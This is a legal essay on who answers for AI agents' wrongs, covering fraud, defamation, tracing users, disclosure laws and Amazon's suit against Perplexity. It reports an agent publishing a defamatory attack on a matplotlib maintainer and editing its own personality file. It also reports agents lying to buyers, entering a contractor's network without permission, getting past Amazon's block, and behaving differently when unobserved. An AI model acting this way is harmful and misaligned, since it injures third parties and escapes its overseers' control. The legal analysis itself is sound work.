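Few users will give such a plain order. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) think many ordinary people might not mind an agent that cut a few legal corners for them. They quote the psychologist Nils Köbis and others, who observed that people seldom tell a delegate to break the rules. More often, people name the result they want and ignore how the delegate gets it.

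Köbis and other colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2025 by paying people more for reporting a higher die roll. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves. When an AI reported it for them and they could set it a broad goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, about 14% were honest.

The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes people who act purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. The car sale could involve any of these.

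| What the dealer did | State of mind | Criminal fraud? | Buyer's civil claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the lie | Purpose | Yes | Fraud |
| Expected a lie and arranged not to see it | Wilful blindness | Probably | Fraud |
| Suspected a lie and let the agent carry on | Recklessness | Courts differ | Probably fraud |
| Told the agent to be honest, but it lied | Negligence at most | No | Can usually cancel the sale |

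The Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness, from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A dealer who saw the agent lie to one buyer, switched off the message log and told the agent to sell the next car would probably meet this test, but never opening the log would not be enough on its own.

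The first part of the test is the harder one to apply to agents. The defendant has to expect something fairly specific, but an agent may reach its goal by a route nobody had in mind. A user who thinks "it will probably do something dodgy" may not believe in any particular fact strongly enough to meet the test. Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, so it is less useful for prosecuting crimes that require a purpose to cause harm.

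Recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose the dealer reads the log, sees the agent dodging a question about accidents, and lets it continue. Civil fraud generally covers a person who makes a statement without caring whether it is true, and a court could extend that to someone who lets software make the statement. Criminal fraud requires an intent to defraud, and federal courts differ on whether reckless indifference to the truth is enough. Recklessness is enough for threats under the *Counterman* decision.

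If the dealer told the agent about the crash and instructed it to answer honestly, there is no crime. The buyer can usually still cancel the sale, because American contract law lets people out of a deal they entered because of a material misrepresentation, even an innocent one.

Cancelling a contract does not remedy a break-in. Stan writes that the law would be clear if a person had entered other companies' systems as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did. In the story by Arbel and colleagues, the householder agreed only to a faster internet connection, but the agents used a defence contractor's network. The federal computer-access statute generally requires intentional access, so the householder has a good defence. No one can prosecute the software. A few offences, such as shipping contaminated food, require no guilty mind, but legislatures mostly reserve them for regulated businesses. The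 contractor would have to rely on a negligence claim.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

All these distinctions assume that someone can question the user. At first, nobody could question the user behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post in February 2026. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. Willison (2026) recounts that after Shambaugh rejected its contribution, the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice.

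In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the project required a human contributor and had set the task aside to help newcomers learn. He estimates that a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to the agent's blog rather than to his account.

For days nobody claimed the agent. Shambaugh asked its operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and looked for clues in the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. In a later post, Shambaugh reports that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published its attack eight hours in. The pattern suggested that the agent was running by itself, but didn't identify its operator.

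The operator then came forward, still anonymously, and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. According to the operator's statement, which Shambaugh published, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

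The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. These are one victim's estimates, and he notes that the operator could have invented the whole statement. The legal difference is large because the first possibility suggests carelessness, while the other two would be deliberate.

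His most obvious remedy was a defamation claim. He would have had to identify false statements of fact, because calling someone prejudiced is usually an opinion, which American law protects. He says the post contained invented facts, which may have met this requirement. A private person generally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent, and giving an agent a blog and a combative personality without reading its posts looks negligent. If a court treated him as a public figure, he would have to prove that the operator knew the statements were false or seriously doubted them, which could be difficult if the operator had never read them.

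The six days might support a separate argument, based on an old rule that someone who knowingly leaves a defamatory notice on their own property can be liable for it. It is uncertain how far this rule applies to websites. A claim against GitHub would probably fail, because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects hosts from liability for what their users post. A harassment charge would also be difficult, since those laws usually require an intent to harass and often more than one act.

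Each of these claims requires an identifiable defendant, but the operator confessed without revealing their identity. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

By contrast, readers knew whom to blame when the technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Ars withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised.

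### How a court order can unmask a user

An American plaintiff can sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to send subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence, to companies that may know who the person is. Because the Constitution protects anonymous speech, many courts first require some proof that the claim is sound. Under a New Jersey decision, *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), the plaintiff must try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the claim against the speaker's right to anonymity. A victim of fraud usually has less to prove at this stage, because fraud gets little protection as speech.

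For a post like the one about Shambaugh, the search would start with the host, which typically has an email address and the internet addresses the account connected from. An internet address may lead to a home internet provider, which can match it to a subscriber, or to a company that rents out servers. The server company and the model providers may have payment details. The payment company can then name the cardholder, and banks have to check their customers' identities.

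Attempts to trace an agent to its user most often fail at linking the account to a person. Many free accounts require only an email address, so the company may have little else to hand over. Companies also delete logs, sometimes before the court has ruled on the first subpoena. Even when the records lead to someone, they identify only the internet subscriber or cardholder, who may not be the person who ran the agent.

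Using several model providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, makes it harder for any one of them to notice misuse. But it may leave billing records at several companies, and a plaintiff may need only one of those records to identify the user. An open-weight model run on the user's own computer leaves no such records. The agent still needs an internet connection, and usually an account wherever it posts or buys, so a plaintiff would still have some places to look, though fewer.

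A name also doesn't prove what the user intended. A plaintiff can generally use a civil subpoena to get account records from a communications company, but not the contents of messages, and it is unsettled whether that limit covers a conversation with an AI provider. The plaintiff may have to get the instructions from the defendant, who has had time to delete them. Police can get more than account records with a warrant. But O'Keefe and colleagues note that investigators lose the leverage they might have over a human accomplice, because an agent has no selfish reason to betray its principal in return for a lighter sentence.

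In many states a defamation claim expires after a year, so a lawsuit there over the February 2026 post would have to begin by February 2027. Some courts will not let a plaintiff replace "John Doe" with a real name after the deadline.

A determined plaintiff can still disrupt and identify anonymous users. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unknown people in Virginia, alleging that they had used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its AI services. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, which disrupted the group before Microsoft publicly named anyone. About two months after suing, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Few victims have Microsoft's investigators or budget, and a judgment against someone in Iran may be impossible to collect.

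### What a one-in-ten chance of being traced does to a penalty

A penalty deters people only to the extent that they expect to pay it. If someone who weighs only gains against losses has a one-in-ten chance of being traced, a $100,000 penalty deters them as much as a $10,000 penalty they were sure to pay, so a fraud that brings in $15,000 would still be worth committing.

The next table uses invented figures to add three complications. A court can't collect more than the user owns, it may be unable to enforce a judgment abroad, and an open-weight model leaves fewer records. The table assumes that everyone who is traced is also found liable.

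| User | Chance of being traced | Average amount collected if traced | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has ample assets, uses a commercial agent | 1 in 10 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Owns only $5,000 | 1 in 10 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Lives abroad, where one judgment in five is enforceable | 1 in 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Runs an open-weight model at home | 1 in 50 | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| All three | 1 in 50 | $1,000 | $20 |

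A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of tracing the offender, but only up to a point. If a fraud causes $100,000 of harm and one offender in ten is traced, that offender would have to pay $1 million for the expected penalty to match the harm. Of this, $900,000 would be punitive damages, nine times the victim's loss. American courts can rarely go much higher, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional. If only one offender in 50 were traced, punitive damages would have to be 49 times the loss.

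Raising a financial penalty above $5,000 also has no added effect on a user who owns only $5,000. Insurance is unlikely to cover the rest, since liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Prison can deter people without money, but criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters more than the length of the sentence. On that evidence, raising the chance of tracing a user from one in ten to one in five would deter more than doubling the penalty, although either change doubles the expected penalty.

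Agents also let one person attack many victims. Shambaugh warns that someone with a hundred agents could harm thousands of people. Making more attacks from the same anonymous accounts may add little to the offender's risk of being traced, because an investigator who can't trace one attack probably can't trace the others. If each attack instead carried an independent one-in-ten chance of exposure, an offender who made ten would have about a 65% chance of being traced at least once.

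After his own case, Shambaugh called for rules that would make operators liable and agents traceable to their owners, and for platforms to have a duty to enforce those rules. Under some proposals, a trusted body would keep users' names in case a court needs them. All of these measures would make users easier to trace, but only if they stay within the system.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

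O'Keefe and colleagues propose a safeguard that does not depend on finding the user. They want agents to serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when getting caught would hurt its principal too much. A law-following agent would refuse to tell the buyer that the car had never had an accident, which would protect the buyer even if no court could find the dealer.

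O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers no longer need to program a short list of legal rules into a machine, as earlier writers mostly imagined, because models can read statutes and court decisions and reason about them. OpenAI already instructs its models to comply with applicable laws. O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and place legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them rights or legal personality.

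Many of those duties depend on a state of mind. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to infer one, such as treating an agent as knowing any information someone has given it. If the dealer had given the agent the crash report, the agent would count as knowing that its statement was false.

A dishonest dealer could withhold the crash report from the agent, which would then repeat the lie with no sign that it was false. The attack on Shambaugh raises a similar problem. If an agent doesn't detect that it has made up a claim, it can't recognise that it is about to defame someone. A duty to check damaging claims before publishing them would help more than a duty not to defame.

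Malicious users can also choose a different model. Riedl and Desai explain that companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a user can obtain a base model, which has not had this training, and run it privately. This takes suitable hardware and some skill. O'Keefe and colleagues expect demand for henchmen, agents that will break the law for their principals, because every legal constraint makes an agent slightly less useful to its principal. They consider making it unlawful to knowingly possess a henchman, but enforcing that rule would require finding the people who have one. They also raise the possibility of chips that run only certified agents, which would drastically restrict everyone's computers to stop a minority of users.

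Training is not fully reliable either. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current methods do not strongly guarantee that even an honest user's agent will obey the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could place duties on agents without making them persons, but doubts that developers can keep agents obedient. An agent might comply during tests and behave differently when it expects no one to check.

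Which laws an agent should follow, and how strictly, is also unsettled. O'Keefe and colleagues put core criminal, constitutional and tort law first, and would allow some risk where the law is unclear. They are most confident about requiring AI agents used by government to pass a test before use, because officials often have immunity from lawsuits. They are undecided about requiring this of private agents. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) still describes the technology only as "plausibly desirable".

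The proposal would probably be most useful for users who meant no harm. The householder who wanted faster internet would gladly have accepted an agent that refused to enter a neighbour's network. For users who do mean harm, a more promising idea in *Law-Following AI* is to have the other party to a transaction check the agent. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent without a credential showing it had passed a test of obedience to the law. A bank or a marketplace could do the same, and a fraudster with a private model would then have to forge a credential or pass the agent off as a person.

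## Does existing law require an agent to say what it is and for whom it acts?

A fraudster who passes an agent off as a person is lying, but most agents that deal with strangers only omit that they are software, and sometimes that they work for someone else. The common law is lenient about such omissions. Its rules on them are much older than software, because buyers have long had reasons to send someone else to buy for them.

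### Why a human agent may usually keep quiet

Suppose the traveller had sent a human assistant with full authority to book the $900 hotel room. Who owes the hotel the money would depend on what the assistant told the hotel. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) distinguishes three situations.

| What the hotel knows | The traveller is | Who owes the $900 |
|---|---|---|
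| The assistant is booking for the traveller, by name | A disclosed principal | The traveller |
| The assistant is booking for a client, but not which one | An unidentified principal | The traveller and the assistant |
| Only that the assistant wants a room | An undisclosed principal | The traveller and the assistant |

The parties can agree otherwise, and the hotel can collect only once. Desai and Riedl explain that a seller who doesn't know who the principal is cannot judge whether the principal will pay, so the law lets the seller rely on the person it dealt with. The risk of owing $900 gives the assistant a good reason to name the traveller, but the assistant generally has no duty to do so.

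The other party to a contract cannot treat an agent's failure to disclose the principal as fraud, according to an old treatise reproduced in Chest of Books' *Rights Of Principal On Contract*. In *Kelly Asphalt Block Co. v. Barber Asphalt Paving Co.* (1914), a paving company suspected that a competitor would not sell to it, so it bought paving blocks through a man who never mentioned whom he was buying for. The blocks were defective. New York's highest court let the hidden buyer sue over them because the man had not lied. Dempster, in *The Undisclosed Principal Doctrine*, calls this rule an anomaly in the common law because it gives a stranger rights under a contract with someone who did not know the stranger existed.

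Human agents sometimes have a duty not to reveal whom they act for. The *Restatement* forbids them to disclose a principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes. For example, a wealthy collector may want to remain anonymous in a negotiation because their name would raise the price. An agent who revealed the name to help the seller would wrong the collector.

The law is stricter about false denials. Under section 6.11 of the *Restatement*, a seller may cancel the contract if a human agent falsely denies acting for someone else, provided the agent or the principal had notice that the seller would not have dealt with the principal. The seller in *Kelly Asphalt* might have escaped the contract if it had asked the man whether he was buying for somebody else and he had falsely said no.

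An English court went further in *Said v Butt* (1920). A theatre had refused to sell a first-night ticket to a man who had made accusations against its staff, so he got a friend to buy one. The court held that the man had no contract with the theatre, although his friend had not lied.

Human agents can also be liable if they wrongly claim to have permission. Under section 6.10, anyone who purports to make a contract for another person implicitly promises that they have the power to do so. This promise is called the warranty of authority. Suppose the assistant told the hotel that the booking was for the traveller, but the traveller had asked only for a list of hotels and so owes nothing. If the hotel can resell the room for only $500, the assistant owes it the missing $400. The hotel has no such claim if it knew that the assistant lacked authority, if the assistant had told it not to assume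 any, or if the traveller later accepts the booking. Riedl and Desai point out that this warranty spares a seller from verifying the agent's authority.

### What goes missing when software keeps quiet

Software cannot be an agent in the legal sense (Kleinberger 2011). If a court applied the rules to software by analogy, their main sanction would no longer work.

Suppose an agent with its own email address orders $5,000 of food from a caterer and never mentions a client. If a human event planner did this, the caterer could sue the planner for the $5,000 without learning who the client was. Software cannot be a party to the contract and has nothing to pay with, so the caterer must find the client or bear the loss. The warranty of authority fails for the same reason. Desai and Riedl add that software does not worry about liability as a person does, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make an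 agent disclose more.

Under one untested theory, the provider is the user's legal agent and the software is the provider's tool. If a court accepted this theory, a provider whose software ordered the food without naming the user would, like the planner, also owe the $5,000. Providers would then have a strong reason to build AI agents that name their users.

In an ordinary web booking, the counterparty may be able to identify the principal without realising that anyone is acting for them. H2O's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), a teaching text, marks this combination as "not possible" when it sorts cases by whether the counterparty knows that it is dealing with a human agent and whether it knows who the principal is.

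AI agents routinely identify the person they act for without disclosing that they are software. When an agent types the traveller's name into a booking form, the hotel learns who its guest is but not that software made the booking. A secretary who uses an employer's login does much the same. The hotel has somebody to sue, which is what agency law was designed to provide. But rules about the identity of principals don't help a hotel find out whether it is dealing with software.

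Under the *Restatement*, an undisclosed principal can also be liable if they know that a human agent is exceeding the authority they were given, know that others may rely on the agent's actions, and take no reasonable steps to warn them. Applied to software, this rule would cover a user who sees a notification that their agent has placed an unauthorised order and ignores it while the caterer buys the ingredients.

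### Riedl and Desai's disclosure problem

Riedl and Desai trace part of the trouble to the standard model of an agent in computer science, which has only two parties, the agent and the programmer or user who gives it an objective. Agency law has always had a third, the person on the other side of the deal. Riedl and Desai call the omission of this third party the "disclosure problem", because a seller cannot decide whether to do business with a principal it has never heard of.

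The same omission affects how developers train models. Most aim to make them helpful, honest and harmless, where honesty mainly means giving the user accurate information. That was enough for chatbots, because users know they are talking to a model and usually nobody else is involved. Riedl and Desai propose extending honesty so that an agent also tells third parties that it is an AI and whom it represents.

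Developers could presumably use their existing methods to train an agent to say what it is and for whom it acts. They already train a model on examples of preferred responses, then use ratings from people or another model to encourage good answers and discourage bad ones. Some of the examples could show an agent disclosing this at the start of a negotiation.

Riedl and Desai illustrate the need for disclosure with bots that book restaurant tables and resell them. If the reseller finds no buyer, the restaurant has an empty table and may have nobody to charge except the agent's developer, if it can identify them. The same restaurant might welcome an agent booking for a regular customer, and disclosure would let it accept that booking while refusing the reseller's. Riedl and Desai suggest that a future court might hold developers liable for harm if they hide the agent or its principal, or don't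 train the agent to disclose them.

The reseller, however, has a strong incentive to give the agent a false name, and the agent usually cannot check it. Training is better suited to making agents disclose that they are software, because that is true whatever their users tell them.

Riedl and Desai also want agents to be loyal to their principals, and loyalty sometimes conflicts with disclosure. A human buyer working for the collector could lawfully keep the collector's name secret and get a better price than an AI agent that always named its principal. A more modest rule would let the AI agent decline to name the collector but not lie, which is roughly how the law treats human agents.

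Desai and Riedl's later article is closer to this position. They acknowledge that agency law encourages disclosure without requiring it, and they focus on whether the counterparty should know that an AI agent is acting. They argue for training agents to disclose this, both to address fears about secret activity and to let a business refuse a product that exploits its rules or causes too many returns and disputed charges. They consider the principal's name less important because they think payment systems already give sellers most of the information they need.

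### Laws that make bots identify themselves

Some legislatures require disclosure of automation, usually with company chatbots in mind. An early example, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity, but only if the bot's user also intends to deceive that person about the content of the message to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

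The car dealer who hid a crash would probably break this law if the agent posed as a human salesperson. The traveller would not break it, because nothing in the hotel booking is false. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement depends on other statutes, such as the Unfair Competition Law.

Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer to disclose it if the consumer clearly asks. Professionals in occupations that the state's Department of Commerce regulates must disclose it without being asked when the conversation is high-risk, for example because the AI collects health data or gives financial advice. Neither duty depends on an intent to deceive. A business is safe from enforcement if its AI clearly identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout. A business cannot defend a breach of Utah's consumer laws by arguing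 that the AI made the offending statement.

Maine's law, also from 2025, applies when a business uses a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human. The business must then give clear notice that it is not.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to tell those people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious (Paul, Weiss, *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*). This applies even if the person is not a customer. If Meta's Muse calls a restaurant in Paris, the employee who answers is entitled to be told that the caller is software.

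The duty is less clear if Muse fills in the restaurant's web form and no employee is involved. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists conditions for the duty, including that the system must be intended to interact with natural persons and that the interaction must be direct.

Conventus Law notes that the Act never uses the word "agent", and that the European Commission considered adding provisions on agents when it revised the Act but covered them in guidelines instead. Under the draft guidelines that Conventus Law discusses, if a provider can't tell whether its agent will interact with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever such an interaction is reasonably foreseeable. That could cover a booking agent that might end up in a live chat with hotel staff.

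DLA Piper (2026) reads the guidelines as requiring agents that book, negotiate or buy to disclose both that they are AI and whom they act for, and Stephenson Harwood agrees that an agent must say whom it acts for. No other general rule discussed here goes so far, but the legal basis for requiring agents to disclose their principal is weak. Article 50 requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines interpret the Act and cannot amend it, so a court could decide that the Commission had added a duty the Act does not contain.

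The status of the European Commission's transparency guidelines was also uncertain for a time. The Commission approved the text on 20 July, but the cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The web page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions.

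Two bills would impose broader disclosure duties than the state laws above. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would require anyone who uses a bot that could pass for a human to ensure that it identifies itself at first contact and answers truthfully if asked. A committee kept the bill from advancing in August 2025, and the two-year session has since ended, so a legislator would probably have to reintroduce it. The March version of the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1886* (2026) would treat a failure to disclose the use of AI in a business conversation as a deceptive trade practice.

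| Law or bill | Who must disclose | To whom | What | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Anyone using a bot to deceive for a sale or a vote | Any person in California, including a company | That it is a bot | No time stated | None in the section itself |
| Utah | Businesses dealing with consumers; regulated professionals | Consumers; people receiving the service | That it is AI | If asked; at the start for high-risk professional services | Up to $2,500 per violation |
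| Maine | Businesses | Consumers | That it is not human | When a reasonable consumer could be misled | Remedies for unfair trade practices |
| EU AI Act, article 50(1) | Providers | Any human being who deals with the system directly | That it is AI; also the principal, on the law firms' reading of the guidelines | By the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
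| California AB 410 (stalled) | Anyone using a bot that could pass for human | Any person, including a company | That it is a bot | At first contact, and truthfully if asked | $1,000 per violation |
| Minnesota SF 1886 (March 2026 version) | Anyone acting in the course of business | Individuals in a text or voice conversation | That it is AI | No time stated | Damages, plus up to $1,000 set by statute; up to $5 million if the state sues |

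### The business that meets a customer's agent

Dave Strauss, the London restaurateur, asked a caller whether it was a bot and got a truthful answer. The AI disclosure laws in Utah and Maine would not have required that answer even if his restaurant had been in either state, because they protect consumers who deal with businesses, and Strauss was acting as a business. California's bot law can protect a company, but it covers deception about the content of a message, and a bot that accurately asks for a table for two does not deceive anyone about that.

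This imbalance is understandable, because legislators were worried about companies that fool their customers, and a business can often protect itself by setting terms of use for its website. But a restaurant with one telephone line is not obviously better able to protect itself than a caller using an agent from Meta.

AB 410 would have closed most of the gap, because it covered any user and any counterparty. But it would have been awkward to apply to web forms. Few booking pages have a field for declaring that the visitor is a bot, so a traveller's agent might have had to disclose this in a field meant for something else, such as "special requests".

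SF 1886 might protect Strauss too, because a provider that runs a calling agent is acting in the course of business and whoever answers the restaurant's telephone is an individual. But the drafters seem to have had a company's customer service bot in mind. The bill would also require the provider to offer that individual the option of dealing with a human being. A provider with no staff for this would presumably have to put the diner on the line, even though the diner used the agent to avoid making the call.

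None of the five American measures requires anyone to name the principal. This hardly matters to a consumer talking to a company's chatbot, since the consumer usually knows whose website they are on. But a restaurant that takes a call from a customer's agent has no similar way to tell whom the agent is acting for.

### Where the law does want a name

Rules for particular industries often require customers to disclose who they are, but not whether they are using automation. American banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, and airlines must collect each passenger's full name and date of birth. An agent that books a flight has to supply these details, but it doesn't have to tell the airline that it is software.

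Federal telephone rules apply more directly to an agent that makes phone calls. A call that uses an artificial voice must begin by identifying the business, individual or other entity responsible for initiating it. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, but under a 2025 Supreme Court decision, federal trial courts need not accept that interpretation.

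If an agent calls a New York restaurant to book a table, the rule seems to require it to give a name, but it is not clear whose, because the diner asked for the table and the provider's system placed the call. The rule fits telemarketing better because one company normally both wants the call made and arranges it.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting adds no duty to disclose. UNCITRAL considered including one, particularly for when parties conclude a contract, but did not want separate contract rules for deals made by people and deals made by software. Article 9 instead preserves any disclosure duties that other laws impose, along with their penalties for false or incomplete information.

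The accompanying guide still treats disclosure as valuable. Its examples include the identity of the party deploying the system, notice to people that they are interacting with a system, operating logs and information about malfunctions. It acknowledges that a party may not have all of this, especially if another company runs the system. A traveller could easily give a name but would need the provider's help to hand over the provider's logs.

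### When silence or a false answer becomes misrepresentation

Even if no disclosure statute applies, the law of misrepresentation limits what an agent may do. In American contract law, a party can usually cancel a contract if a false statement led it to agree, the statement was material (likely to influence a reasonable person), and the party was justified in relying on it. Silence normally does not count as a statement. Exceptions include failing to correct an earlier statement that has become misleading, and failing to correct the other side's mistake about a basic assumption of the deal when good faith requires it.

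An agent that books a table in the diner's name ordinarily makes no misrepresentation if nobody asks what it is. If the restaurant asks "Are you a person?" and the agent answers "yes", the statement is false, and the restaurant must then show that the false answer mattered. That would be hard for a restaurant that accepts bookings from anyone. A restaurant that refuses bots because their bookings so often end in no-shows has a good case, especially if it explained this when it asked.

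False statements about the principal are often easier to judge. If a reseller's agent says that a table is for a regular customer, the restaurant has probably relied on a material falsehood, because it would not knowingly have given the table to a reseller.

Some cases fall between silence and a lie. An agent that makes phone calls might have a voice that hesitates and says "um". Courts sometimes treat conduct as a statement, as when a seller winds back a car's mileage counter. But a natural voice also makes a call easier to follow, so on its own it is weak evidence of deception. An agent that ticks a box labelled "I am not a robot" makes a false statement. The website's owner would still have to show that the answer influenced its decision to make the contract, and the box may have been there only to block abusive traffic.

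As in the car sale, an innocent misrepresentation is enough for the restaurant to cancel the booking, so a diner whose agent falsely claimed to be human could lose the table even without knowing about the lie. Similarly, under UNCITRAL's article 10, using an automated system does not, by itself, relieve a party of the legal consequences of breaking a rule. Damages for fraud are harder to get because they require more than an innocent mistake.

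A restaurant that discovers the lie on Thursday can use its right to cancel and give the table to someone else. Once nobody has turned up on Saturday, cancelling would undo the agreement that entitles the restaurant to charge a no-show fee. It would do better to keep the contract in force and bill the diner, provided the name on the booking is real.

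## Can a website insist that agents identify themselves?

Few laws require a customer's AI agent to disclose that it is software, so some businesses require it in their own terms. The "Agent Terms" in Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves in its store. For more than a year, Amazon has tried to enforce this requirement against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, can shop on a user's behalf. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon probably could not use hacking law to enforce the requirement, but did not rule out other means.

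### The browser that looked like Chrome

Every browser sends websites a short label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software requesting a page. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would show when a user had turned on the Assistant, the AI agent in its Comet browser. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon said such a label would let it block the Assistant, which gave Perplexity an obvious reason not to use one.

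In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) accuses Perplexity of disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome. This accusation is less serious than it sounds, because Comet is built on the same open-source code as Chrome, and other browsers built on that code often identify themselves as Chrome too. The letter's other accusations are harder to explain away. Kaba writes that in November 2024 Perplexity was buying goods for customers through Amazon accounts it managed, and that when Amazon objected, it stopped and agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

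Perplexity's Comet Assistant was shopping on Amazon by August 2025. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)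 reports that the appeals court paused the order on the day it was due to take effect.

### What happens when Comet orders paper towels

The appeal depended on which computer talks to which. The judges found the clearest account in a brief supporting Perplexity from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and several allies. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant for paper towels:

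1. The browser, on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes a screenshot.
3. The user's computer sends the screenshot and the request to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's AI systems choose the next step and send instructions back.
5. The Assistant clicks or types as instructed, and the browser sends the result to Amazon.

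EFF adds in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that the user's Amazon password stays on the user's device and that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that, although EFF had taken a side, the judges thought its description matched what both companies had told them.

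### Why the court decided that the user enters Amazon

On 4 August 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, vacated the injunction. To win under the federal statute, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorised access, and so obtained information. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The court addressed whether Perplexity had "accessed" a computer and did not go on to the other requirements.

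In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court explained that accessing a computer means entering the system or a particular part of it, such as a database. The statute punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and the Ninth Circuit read "whoever" to mean a person. It held that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

That step alone does not clear Perplexity, because the statute's "whoever" includes companies, and a company that uses a tool to access a computer has still accessed it. The court therefore had to decide whose tool the Assistant was. It held that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity only receives screenshots and sends instructions.

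Amazon disputed this conclusion when it asked for a rehearing. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's argument that a user may say only "order paper towels", after which Perplexity's systems pick Amazon, present the user's stored login and click through the account. By this argument, the user never chose to visit Amazon. That has some force when the order names no shop, but none when the user writes "buy this on Amazon". Even when the order is vague, the Assistant can use the account only because the user logged in to it, and most people who do that expect the agent to shop there.

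The ruling on the California statute is less convincing. That law also covers anyone who knowingly *causes* a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include giving a computer instructions or causing input to it. The court said the question is still who accesses the computer or causes the access, and again concluded that it was the user. But more than one party can cause the same access, and Perplexity's servers determine each click.

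### How the court got past *Power Ventures*

Amazon had a precedent with very similar facts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company gathered people's social media accounts in one place and used their Facebook accounts, with their permission, to promote itself. Facebook told the company by letter to stop and blocked its IP address, but the company kept accessing Facebook by other means. The Ninth Circuit held that the company had broken the federal statute, because the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. Judge Chesney relied on that decision.

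The appeals judges answered that *Power Ventures* dealt mostly with authorisation and little with access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without first passing through a user's machine, whereas Perplexity's instructions reach Amazon only through the user's computer.

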